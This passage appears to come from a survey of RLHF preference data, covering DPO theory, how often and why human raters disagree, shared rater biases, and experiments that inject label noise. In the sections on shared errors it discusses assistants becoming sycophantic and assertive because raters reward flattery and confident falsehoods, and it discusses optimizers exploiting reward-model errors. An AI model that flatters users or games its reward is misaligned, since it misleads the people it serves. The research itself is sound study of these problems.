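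Their remedy, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a finite target. When the two answers are the only alternatives and equally common in the data, a unanimous label moves the log of the ratio by $0.5/\beta$, while a true 80 percent share would move it by $0.3/\beta$. One label therefore still overstates the preference, but by a limited amount that a larger $\beta$ can offset. IPO doesn't solve the problem of pooled raters, because it directly optimizes the average win rate, the same criterion that standard reward models optimize implicitly.

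The DPO loss also depends only on how the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes, so it doesn't determine how likely each answer becomes. Wills and colleagues point out that training can improve the ratio while making both answers less likely, which means some other answer must become more likely. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that when a dataset contains pairs on which raters split, the best solution under DPO can give high probability to text that no rater preferred.

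Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) try to bring pessimism back in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They train several assistants on separate parts of the data and combine them so that only answers the assistants agree on do well. As in Zhu and colleagues' result, the guarantee requires the data to cover one good assistant's answers well, but not every possible assistant's. It holds in the tabular setting, where the method learns about each answer separately, without generalising from one to another.

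### What carries over to large neural networks

The results about what the labels contain apply to any model trained on them, however large. Random flips still lower the majority's observed share of votes, and one-sided errors can still reverse the majority. A larger network can't recover how strongly people feel from votes that don't record it. The claim that scores rank answers exactly by average win rate is less certain to hold for a large network, because changing one answer's score also changes the scores of similar answers, and because developers compare some pairs more often than others.

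Wills and colleagues prove for one class of neural networks that a larger network cannot eliminate the error that arises when preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. If 10 percent of the pooled raters' votes in the table flip at random, so that no vote is unanimous, the sum is 2.20. A larger network can reduce the part of the excess loss that comes from limited capacity, but the excess loss cannot fall below a minimum proportional to the average square of these sums. The proof covers networks with bounded scores and preferences that stay away from 0 and 100 percent.

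A higher loss doesn't have to mean worse choices. Random label flips also break the Bradley–Terry model, which requires the log-odds of A over B and B over C to add up to the log-odds of A over C. If 80 percent prefer A to B, 80 percent prefer B to C, and the clean preferences fit the model, flipping a quarter of the labels makes that sum too large by 0.29, but the order of the three answers stays the same. Wills and colleagues can guarantee that a small excess loss limits how often the model ranks pairs wrongly, but they caution that ranking pairs correctly doesn't establish that an assistant's own answers have improved.

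Even with a large reward model, an optimizer that searches among scores with errors will favor answers whose scores are too high. The figures of 1.77 and 2.51 do not carry over to large models, because they assume normal, independent errors, and similar answers probably receive similar errors. If three-quarters of the error variance were common to all 16 answers, the overestimate would fall from 1.77 to 0.88. But if the reward model overrated a whole style of answer, optimization would steer the assistant towards that style.

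The guarantee for lower confidence bounds transfers least to real reward models. Developers train a real model's features along with its weights, so there is no fixed $\phi$ from which to compute the uncertainty term. Zhu and colleagues say that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network and suggest heuristic substitutes. They extend the error bound to some nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term that doesn't vanish as data grow, and removing it remains an open problem. A pessimistic reward model can also fail if its uncertainty estimate is wrong, a possibility that the linear theory rules out by construction.

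The two main results for DPO describe different stages of training. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the end point, where the loss can fall no further. A network able to fit every label would drive its probabilities to extremes there. Im and Li describe the early steps, when the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, and find that a model can tolerate many randomly flipped labels. Developers usually stop well before the end point, which is a reason to give the milder result more weight. But Im and Li's proof covers only single-token answers, and neither result establishes how far the probabilities of a large assistant writing full paragraphs move towards the extremes before training stops.

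## Studies of raters: how often they disagree, and why

Whether the theoretical problems matter in practice depends on how raters disagree. Developers can mostly offset random slips by collecting more labels, but shared mistakes and real differences of taste can change which answer training favours. Researchers have often measured how much raters disagree but have less often studied why, and the best-known figures on causes come from a few hundred hand-checked examples.

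### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers and choose the same answer 73 times. Their raw agreement is 73 percent, compared with about 50 percent if both had chosen by tossing a coin.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater chose at random but kept the same overall proportions of choices. Kappa is 0 when raters agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If $P_o$ is 0.73 and both raters pick the first answer half the time, $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.46.

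The correction matters most when one judgement is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters label 100 single answers as safe or unsafe, and each calls 90 of them safe. They would agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 86 percent, kappa is only 0.22, although their raw agreement is higher than in the first example.

When raters also rate how strong their preference is, researchers often use a weighted kappa. The quadratic version penalizes each mismatch by the square of its distance on the scale. On a five-point scale from "A is clearly better" to "B is clearly better", a one-step mismatch gets a penalty of 1 and a complete reversal gets 16.

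Neither statistic shows why raters disagree. Raw agreement of 73 percent could come from raters who each pick the better answer 84 percent of the time and make random mistakes otherwise. It could also come from raters who make no mistakes, if 84 percent of them prefer one answer in each pair and 16 percent prefer the other. Or raters might be unanimous on 46 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest.

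### Measured agreement

Published agreement rates come from quite different study designs. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another, separately for the screened raters who supplied the training data and the unscreened raters who checked the result. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers also judged pairs of summaries themselves.

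For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with the model and choose between two replies at each turn. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and it selected them for the quality of their writing, not for agreement. At one stage, about 20 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the data. The researchers later compared the workers' choices with their own.

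Other groups collected several judgements per pair. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, four raters who had passed a screening test on easy examples judged each pair. Students labeled the data for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, and in a second condition gave a single overall preference. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had four people compare each of 500 pairs and checked the fourth person's choice against the majority of the first three. It gave half a point when either the fourth person or the majority, but not both, called the pair a tie.

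| Source | Whose judgements | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with one another | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with one another | 77.3% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with one another | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% |
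| *HREF* | Each rater with the other three | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | Students, on helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB* | Students, on harmlessness | 86% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, overall preference | 61.65% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, on helpfulness alone | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, on safety alone | 66.53% |
| Bansal and colleagues | A fourth rater with the majority of three | 62.7% |

Most of the agreement rates fall between 60 and 77 percent, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.2 to 0.54 for a balanced choice between two answers. Anthropic's researchers called their 63 percent agreement with workers poor, while Ouyang and colleagues called 73 percent agreement among raters quite high given how complex the task was. These two figures measure different kinds of agreement.

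InstructGPT's unscreened raters agreed more than its screened ones, so screening does not obviously explain high agreement. However, the two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty, since the unscreened raters produced none of the training data. Difficulty affects agreement considerably. In the summary project, agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the most proficient raters on the easiest. In *HREF*, it ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent depending on the type of task.

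The number of options also affects the agreement rate. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers agreed with paid raters on only 46 percent of summaries and 38 percent of texts written to convey a sentiment. They chose among four texts, so random guesses would match 25 percent of the time. Agreement of 46 percent gives a kappa of about 0.28, slightly higher than the kappa for Anthropic's 63 percent agreement on two options.

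Ties also affect how often raters disagree. After *ResponseRank* (2025) filtered the public dataset MultiPref by answer length, 26 percent of the remaining judgements were ties. A rater who must pick a winner in such a case chooses more or less arbitrarily, which lowers agreement even though nobody has misjudged anything. When raters can declare a tie, outright reversals are less common. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house raters and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs. Among judgements that named a winner, the two groups matched in 77 percent of cases and reversed each other in 6.5 percent. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, so its training data contain fewer near-ties than its workers saw.

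In the summary project, taking the majority vote of three raters raised their agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, which helps to distinguish between explanations for the disagreement. If raters and researchers each picked the more popular answer about 83 percent of the time, voting should raise agreement to 78 percent. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, voting would not help. So in most contested pairs, people probably did tend to prefer one summary, but the result can't show whether they preferred it for its quality or because it suited a majority taste.

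### Disagreement among several raters

For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose creators had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four people. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and Wang's team used the scores to work out who preferred which answer. Most of the prompts came from real users.

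A pair of answers counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverged. Agreement between raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater strongly preferred one answer and at least one strongly preferred the other.

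The 39 percent share and InstructGPT's 27 percent disagreement measure different things. A single dissenter among four raters can make a pair of answers count as divergent. If four raters each chose the more popular answer 84 percent of the time, any two of them would agree 73 percent of the time, but all four would agree on only half the pairs. A dataset with more raters per pair will therefore appear to contain more disagreement.

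Nvidia removed pairs on which raters disagreed strongly from the usual public version of HelpSteer2, leaving about 10,000. Training on that version therefore leaves out many of the contested cases.

### Clear mistakes in the labels

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues searched for bad labels in Anthropic's public dataset. They took eight reward models that ranked highly on a public benchmark and counted how many agreed with each human label. None agreed with 7.1 percent of the labels, and only one to three agreed with another 18.7 percent. They conclude that over a quarter of the dataset is highly unreliable.

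That conclusion relies heavily on the reward models, which were trained on other preference data and may have biases of their own. The models also often disagreed with one another. All eight matched the human label for only 42.4 percent of the helpfulness pairs and 22.3 percent of the harmlessness pairs.

In the more informative part of the study, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each of four levels of reward-model support and had three people judge them again, with written explanations. Unlike Anthropic's workers, these people could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad".

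Where no reward model supported the original label and the new raters also rejected it, 64 percent of the problems were plain mislabeling. In one pair that no reward model supported, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original worker preferred advice to talk to the dog about what it needs over a suggestion of a dog bed and toys. If the 64 percent rate held for every pair that no reward model supported, such mistakes would affect just under 5 percent of the dataset. Pairs where some reward models agreed with the label could contain more.

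The causes were very different where the new raters disagreed with one another. Mislabeling caused 2 percent of these disagreements. In 37 percent, raters applied different thresholds, as when one finds two vague answers equally useless and another finds one slightly better. In 29 percent, they used different criteria. For example, a user wants software that reads books aloud, and raters must choose between an answer that asks about budget and file format and one that immediately names a program. Another 28 percent involved subjective requests, such as travel tips.

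A developer who discarded every contested pair would therefore remove many pairs that reflect differences of taste and keep many that are clearly mislabeled. This contrast is partly a result of the method, since people can only call a label clearly wrong if they agree on the right one. Even so, disagreement is a poor guide to which pairs are mislabeled.

Yeh and colleagues also found harmlessness pairs in which both answers were bad. In one pair, both answers help the user plan a burglary. The new raters had higher chance-corrected agreement on the harmlessness data than on the helpfulness data, and Yeh and colleagues suggest this was because the raters so readily agreed that both answers were bad. If the raters had been forced to choose, the data would have shown a preference for one answer instead of this agreement.

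### Differences of taste and interpretation

Zhang and colleagues tried to explain why raters disagree. They developed a list of causes from 100 pairs in each dataset on which raters had diverged, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each to check that they applied the list consistently. They could assign several causes to a pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
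| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Raters sometimes disagree about length. For example, one user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer discusses considerations for 356 words, and the second says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Raters also disagree when a prompt is unclear, such as a request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database software. In one answer, the model describes itself as a robust server, while in the other it produces a command prompt and waits for input. In MultiPref, 20 percent of the diverging pairs involved two refusals, which raters judged differently for their tone or explanation.

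*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) uses this work to argue that developers should preserve disagreement for its own sake. It reports that raters disagree on over 30 percent of examples in the two datasets, and that fewer than 25 percent of those cases should count as pure annotation error.

Both figures go back to Zhang and colleagues, and both need qualification. The first holds only for the combined datasets, whose individual rates of 39 and 24 percent average about 31 percent. The second appears to reverse their statement that factors such as complexity, length or unclear prompts influenced over 75 percent of disagreements. But the causes overlap, so a factor can influence a disagreement without being its only cause.

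The last category in the table comes closest to "annotation error". It covers faults in the assistant's answers, such as invented facts and garbled text. Zhang and colleagues explain that raters can miss such faults or give them different weight. Missing a false claim is a mistake, but noticing it and still preferring the answer for other reasons is not, so the 14 and 24 percent don't measure rater error.

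The share of rater error could also be higher than these figures suggest. Someone who reads two answers afterwards cannot see whether the original rater was paying attention. If a tired rater picked at random between a long answer and a short one, the result would look like a disagreement about length. The people coding the causes agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. With a sample of 100 or fewer, the 24 percent figure also has a margin of error of at least eight percentage points.

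*Safe RLHF* found that agreement between crowdworkers was 7 points higher for helpfulness and 5 points higher for safety when they judged the two separately than when they combined them in one preference. Some of the disagreement over the combined preference therefore probably came from how people weighed one goal against the other. Most of it remained after the separation, though, so competing goals are only part of the explanation.

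Together, these studies are good evidence that some disagreement between raters is genuine rather than label noise, but much weaker evidence of how much of it is genuine.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't solve the problem. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo matched the majority of three people in 60.5 percent of cases, nearly as often as a fourth person did. But Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, it did so for 73.8 percent of pairs on which people's preferences diverged and 73.1 percent of pairs with a clear shared preference.

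Standard reward models had a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between the scores of two responses could identify strongly contested pairs, and the models they trained did slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label did not fix this. It should in theory lead to smaller gaps on contested pairs, but the models failed to carry that pattern over to new pairs.

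### Ratings that conflict with rankings

Raters' judgements also depend on how researchers ask for them. Bansal and colleagues collected two kinds of judgement on the same 500 pairs of answers. Some people scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 7, while others saw both answers and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons, in which the higher score won and equal scores counted as a tie.

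The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6 percent of the pairs. They would match about 33 percent of the time by chance, given how often each produced a tie or a win, so kappa is about 0.11.

Most of the conflict between the two methods involved ties. In 45 percent of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two gave opposite winners in 14.2 percent. Different workers did the two tasks, 13 on each, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one 66 percent of the time, which is similar to the agreement between raters who answer the same question.

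Still, whether raters compare answers or score them separately seems to affect their judgments. GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks on about 42,000 pairs of answers, and its two judgments agreed for only 42 percent of the pairs, although a model's inconsistency may not resemble a person's. The human raters' explanations suggest that people attend to different qualities in the two tasks. In one case, raters who compared the answers liked the second because it was dense and found the first dull. Raters who scored the answers separately marked the second down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

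The choice between ratings and rankings can affect which training procedure seems to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to select the best of 64 answers from a small assistant. They measured how often the selected answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the ranking model's selections won 45.1 percent of the time and the rating model's 39.2 percent, against 33.9 percent without selection. When people scored each answer separately, the ranking model lost its lead, improving the win rate by 4.3 points over no selection while the rating model improved it by 5.

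InstructGPT's main results relied on the same kind of human judgement used to train it. Its large advantage would probably remain under another evaluation method, but small differences between assistants might disappear.

### Errors that raters share

Extra votes can't correct a mistake that most raters make. Suppose 60 percent of raters miss a false claim and prefer the answer that contains it. A majority vote among three raters will choose that answer 65 percent of the time, and a vote among 101 raters will choose it about 98 percent of the time.

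Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward only honest answers, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, although Anthropic's researchers describe such links as probably one of the simplest lies to expose.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then had people mark the errors. Raters were less likely to identify factual errors in assertive answers. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes answers more assertive.

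People's overall preferences follow what they believe to be correct. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a person's judgement of an answer's correctness almost perfectly matched their judgement of its overall quality. If a confident tone makes a false answer seem correct, that answer will probably win the comparison, and raters who all respond to tone this way would agree with one another.

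Raters also reward agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and looked for a cause in existing preference data. Answers that match a user's views are more likely to be preferred, according to the summary of their result in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because users are often right. But Sharma and colleagues also found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

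Anthropic's interface could have introduced a preference for flattery into the data, because raters chose between replies to messages they had written themselves. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, which should weaken this effect but may not remove it.

Later training can strengthen a small bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues, who show that reinforcement learning can make a model endorse users' beliefs more or less often, depending on the answers it gives beforehand. If the answers that endorse a user's belief tend to score higher, optimization makes endorsement more common. Sharma and colleagues' work therefore supports part of the causal claim that Casper and colleagues left open, because it shows that the labels favour sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much of an assistant's sycophancy comes from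 them.

Not every suspected bias appears in every dataset. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, although critics often say that raters favour long answers. The answers in that dataset were all fairly short, so the result may not apply to longer ones. Other research reports an overall preference for length, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Raters can therefore share a bias about one feature of an answer and still genuinely disagree about it.

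### Changes in a rater's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose strain on raters as another source of shared error. Most research on annotator bias concerns fairly stable characteristics, such as identity, beliefs and background. They argue that the same person may also judge differently after long exposure to distressing material or under sustained pressure at work. They hypothesize that strained raters come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that delay practical advice.

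In one model, a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters in an altered state, which changes their chance of preferring a certain kind of answer by $\delta$. The overall preference then moves by $f\delta$. If the state affects 20 percent of labels and raises that chance by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this adds about 0.12 to the score gap.

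Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting content may also change together. This doesn't alter the average shift in the model, but it makes a large workforce less informative than it looks. With clusters of $n$ people and a correlation of $\rho$ between members of the same cluster, the effective number of raters is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the actual number. For 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 48.

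All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure the effect, but they propose how to look for it. They say its size in real RLHF systems is still unknown. Their evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and they acknowledge there is little direct evidence about people who compare assistants' answers.

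The most direct of the five predictions is that raters will increasingly prefer validating answers as their cumulative exposure to distressing content grows. Testing this requires companies' records of who judged what and when. Even with those records, researchers would have to separate the effect of exposure from that of changes in the mix of tasks before drawing a causal conclusion. Outsiders could check whether an assistant gives validating answers mainly to prompts about distress and not to neutral ones. But a company might have designed its assistant to respond that way, so this pattern would not show that the raters' state caused it. The hypothesis is plausible, but the effect has not yet been measured.

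### What an agreement figure cannot show

Agreement measures how similar raters' choices are, so it can be high even when they choose badly. Suppose one assistant invents a source and another admits that it doesn't know of one. If no rater checks, all of them might prefer the response with the invented source. Raw agreement would then be 100 percent, and a developer who used agreement as a measure of quality would trust that label more than most.

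Selecting raters who agree with a company's researchers, as OpenAI partly did, increases the agreement rate even if the researchers share a blind spot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* raises a related concern about testing a model with the same raters who trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy those raters, but not that their judgements capture what matters.

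Low agreement can be equally misleading. If half the raters want the 356-word answer about necklaces and half want the 53-word one, kappa will be near zero on such pairs even if everyone reads carefully and would make the same choice again. Telling raters to prefer short answers could raise kappa, but the labels would then hold less information about what users want.

A developer needs evidence beyond the votes to separate these cases. Asking the same person to judge a pair again, with more time, would help distinguish a slip from a settled preference. Raters' written reasons can reveal that two people understood the prompt differently. Neither method will expose a rater's false belief.

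## Experiments that change the quality of the labels

Researchers can't tell from votes alone which labels are wrong, but they can if they introduce the errors themselves. Some experiments corrupt a known share of a dataset, train an assistant on it and measure the damage. Others correct or reweight real labels on which raters disagreed and test whether the assistant improves. In these experiments, random errors do modest damage until they become very common, and reweighting human votes has mostly brought gains of a few points. Errors that many raters share do more harm, and methods that compare raters with one another can't remove them.

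### Adding errors and measuring the assistant

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used DPO to train small assistants (770 million parameters) on deliberately corrupted preferences. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying in the helpfulness dialogues from Anthropic's public dataset. For each prompt, the starting model wrote eight answers, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They used a larger "gold" reward model, which they had trained on human comparisons, to identify the truly better answer in each pair and to do the final scoring. An assistant's win rate is the share of test prompts on which its answer scored higher than the starting model's.

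The researchers corrupted the gold labels in three ways. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise makes mistakes more likely when two answers are close in quality. At the setting that produced a 20 percent error rate on the summaries, the simulated rater picked the worse answer 47 percent of the time when the gold scores differed by 0.1, but only 10 percent of the time when they differed by 2. Gaussian noise adds a separate random error to each answer's score, and the answer with the higher total is labeled as better, which imitates labels from an inaccurate reward model.

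The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at equal rates. Each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30 percent, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent. At 45 percent noise, the trained assistant still beat the starting model more often than not. Training made the assistant worse only at 50 percent noise, where the labels contain no information.

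The formula given earlier for random flips produces a curve of this shape. Developers need about 6 times as many labels at 30 percent noise as they would with no noise, 25 times as many at 40 percent and 100 times as many at 45 percent. Gao and colleagues stress in their abstract that adding 10 percentage points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 percentage points, but this applies only where the curve is steep. They cite earlier work in which 19 to 37 percent of crowdworkers' preferences conflicted with a reference judgement, and most of that range lies where the curve is gentler.

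They also tested remedies. Raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ didn't help and sometimes hurt, unsurprisingly, since random errors already have much the same effect as a larger $\beta$. Discarding uncertain pairs worked better. With stochastic or Gaussian noise, keeping only pairs whose better answer had at least an 80 percent chance of winning consistently improved the results, even though it removed more than half the data. This filtering didn't help with random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. However, they calculated those chances from the gold reward model, which a developer wouldn't have, so the gains in practice would probably be smaller.

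Im and Li's experiments with Llama models use a narrower measure, how accurately a trained model ranks held-out examples. They raised the noise rate from 0 to 50 percent in steps of 5 points, first by flipping labels at random and then by concentrating the errors on close calls. The results were similar for both kinds of noise and for three training methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a different loss on the same score difference.

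Tolerance to label noise depended on the model as well as the data. On one topic, a desire to remove safety precautions, the researchers measured the distance between each model's internal representations of statements that an AI system with that desire would make and of statements it would not. The distance was 3.3 for a model with 3 billion parameters, 5.1 for one with 8 billion, and 7.2 for a version of the 8-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions. Models with larger distances tolerated more noise. On a second topic, all three distances were larger, and beyond a certain point more separation added little tolerance. Larger and better-trained assistants may therefore cope with more label noise than the small models in most of these experiments, although three models are weak evidence for this.

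### Reward models trained on flipped labels

The best evidence that training tolerates label noise comes from real human and AI preference data. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four widely used public datasets, swapping the winner and loser in a growing share of pairs. The reward models started from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of labels were flipped, both on held-out pairs and on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models rank the better of two answers first.

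The original labels already contained errors, which strengthens the result. If 20 percent of them were wrong, flipping 30 percent of all the labels at random would raise the error rate to 38 percent.

The reward models did lose accuracy when labels were flipped. With 30 percent of labels flipped, they kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs, and typically about 93 percent. These figures understate the loss because guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. A model that fell from 75 to 70 percent accuracy would have kept 93 percent of its accuracy but lost a fifth of its advantage over chance. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dataset did worst, keeping 79 percent. If its peak accuracy was 70 percent, it ended at about 55 percent.

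Shen and colleagues also looked at the probabilities behind the rankings. As noise increased, the predicted chance that the preferred answer would win moved towards 50 percent but mostly stayed on the correct side of it. Theory predicts this shrinkage for random flips. The shrinkage also improved calibration. On one dataset, the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 with 30 percent flips, so the model trained on the original labels was more overconfident.

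Later experiments show the same general pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on labels that record the strength of a preference. Replacing half the labels with arbitrary ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3 to 75.7 percent. Shifting labels along the scale had a much smaller effect, leaving accuracy between 80.8 and 84.6 percent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels differ from the noiseless ones. The results still followed the scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that the trend takes more samples to emerge clearly when labels are noisy.

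These results apply to human raters only to the extent that their mistakes resemble the simulated ones. Random flips don't favour any kind of answer, and even the stochastic and Gaussian errors leave the better answer ahead on average. Human raters miss errors in assertive text and reward links that don't work, so their mistakes favour particular kinds of answer. Flipping labels therefore tests the kind of error that is least harmful in theory. Its results are good evidence against the claim that any substantial amount of noise ruins training, but weak evidence that the errors in real datasets are harmless.

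### Losses that correct for flipped labels

If labels flip at random with a known probability, a developer can remove the resulting bias from the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) develops this idea, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

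Here $\epsilon$ is again the flip rate, $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss for a pair as labeled, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the reversed label a weight of −0.33. Suppose the true label gives a loss of $a$ and the false one a loss of $b$. The rater records the true label with probability $1-\epsilon$, so the average of the corrected loss is

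$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\epsilon)a-\epsilon b\big]+\epsilon\big[(1-\epsilon)b-\epsilon a\big]}{1-2\epsilon} = a$$

The terms in $b$ cancel, and $(1-\epsilon)^2-\epsilon^2$ equals $1-2\epsilon$, so on average training proceeds as if no label had flipped. However, training becomes more sensitive to individual pairs, and this sensitivity grows as $\epsilon$ approaches one half and the denominator approaches zero.

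The method needs an estimate of the flip rate. *Provably Robust DPO* assumes the rate is known in its theory, but in practice chooses it by testing different values on held-out data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that 5 to 20 percent covers most real annotation noise, which is lower than the 20 to 40 percent that Gao and colleagues give for preference data. The ranges may differ partly because of whether disagreement between raters is counted as noise. Correcting for flips at the higher rate would treat many differences of taste as mistakes.

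The correction can also make the estimate worse when errors favour one kind of answer. In the earlier example of raters who skim and mistake length for quality, the short, correct answer gets 40 percent of the votes, and 40 percent of all labels are wrong. A developer who knew that error rate and assumed the errors were random flips would estimate the correct answer's true share as $(0.4-0.4)/(1-0.8)$, or zero. The correction would therefore raise the wrong answer's estimated share from 60 percent to 100 percent.

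Other losses do not need a flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses losses whose values for a label and its reverse sum to a constant. Random flips only rescale and shift such a loss, so its minimum stays in the same place. The experiments include a toy task with pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit is the correct choice and 10 to 40 percent of labels are flipped. This protection also applies only when flips in both directions are equally likely.

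*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reversed the labels on pairs that were probably mislabeled and retrained the reward model, which then performed better on validation data. It also tested label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than certain that the preferred response is better. With a target of 90 percent, the ideal gap between the two responses' scores is about 2.2, whereas a target of 100 percent pushes the gap towards infinity. Smoothing helped most on the pairs with the strongest preferences, where the model had otherwise reduced its loss to nearly zero by learning surface patterns. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) counts 13 published ways to clean preference data, including re-labeling by a language model and filtering by a reward model, and notes that researchers had rarely compared them under the same conditions.

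### Estimating which raters to trust

When a dataset records several votes per pair and who cast them, a developer can estimate how reliable each rater is. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* with a method they call Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). The method addresses the critics' complaint that ordinary training treats a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote alike.

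RGPO assumes that each pair has one hidden true preference: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a three-by-three table whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $k$ when the true preference is $t$. A careful rater's matrix has large numbers on the diagonal, while the matrix of a rater who avoids committing has large numbers in the column for ties.

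Neither the matrices nor the true preferences are known, so RGPO estimates them in turn, a procedure called expectation–maximization. The first step takes the current matrices as given and calculates the probability of each possible true preference for every pair:

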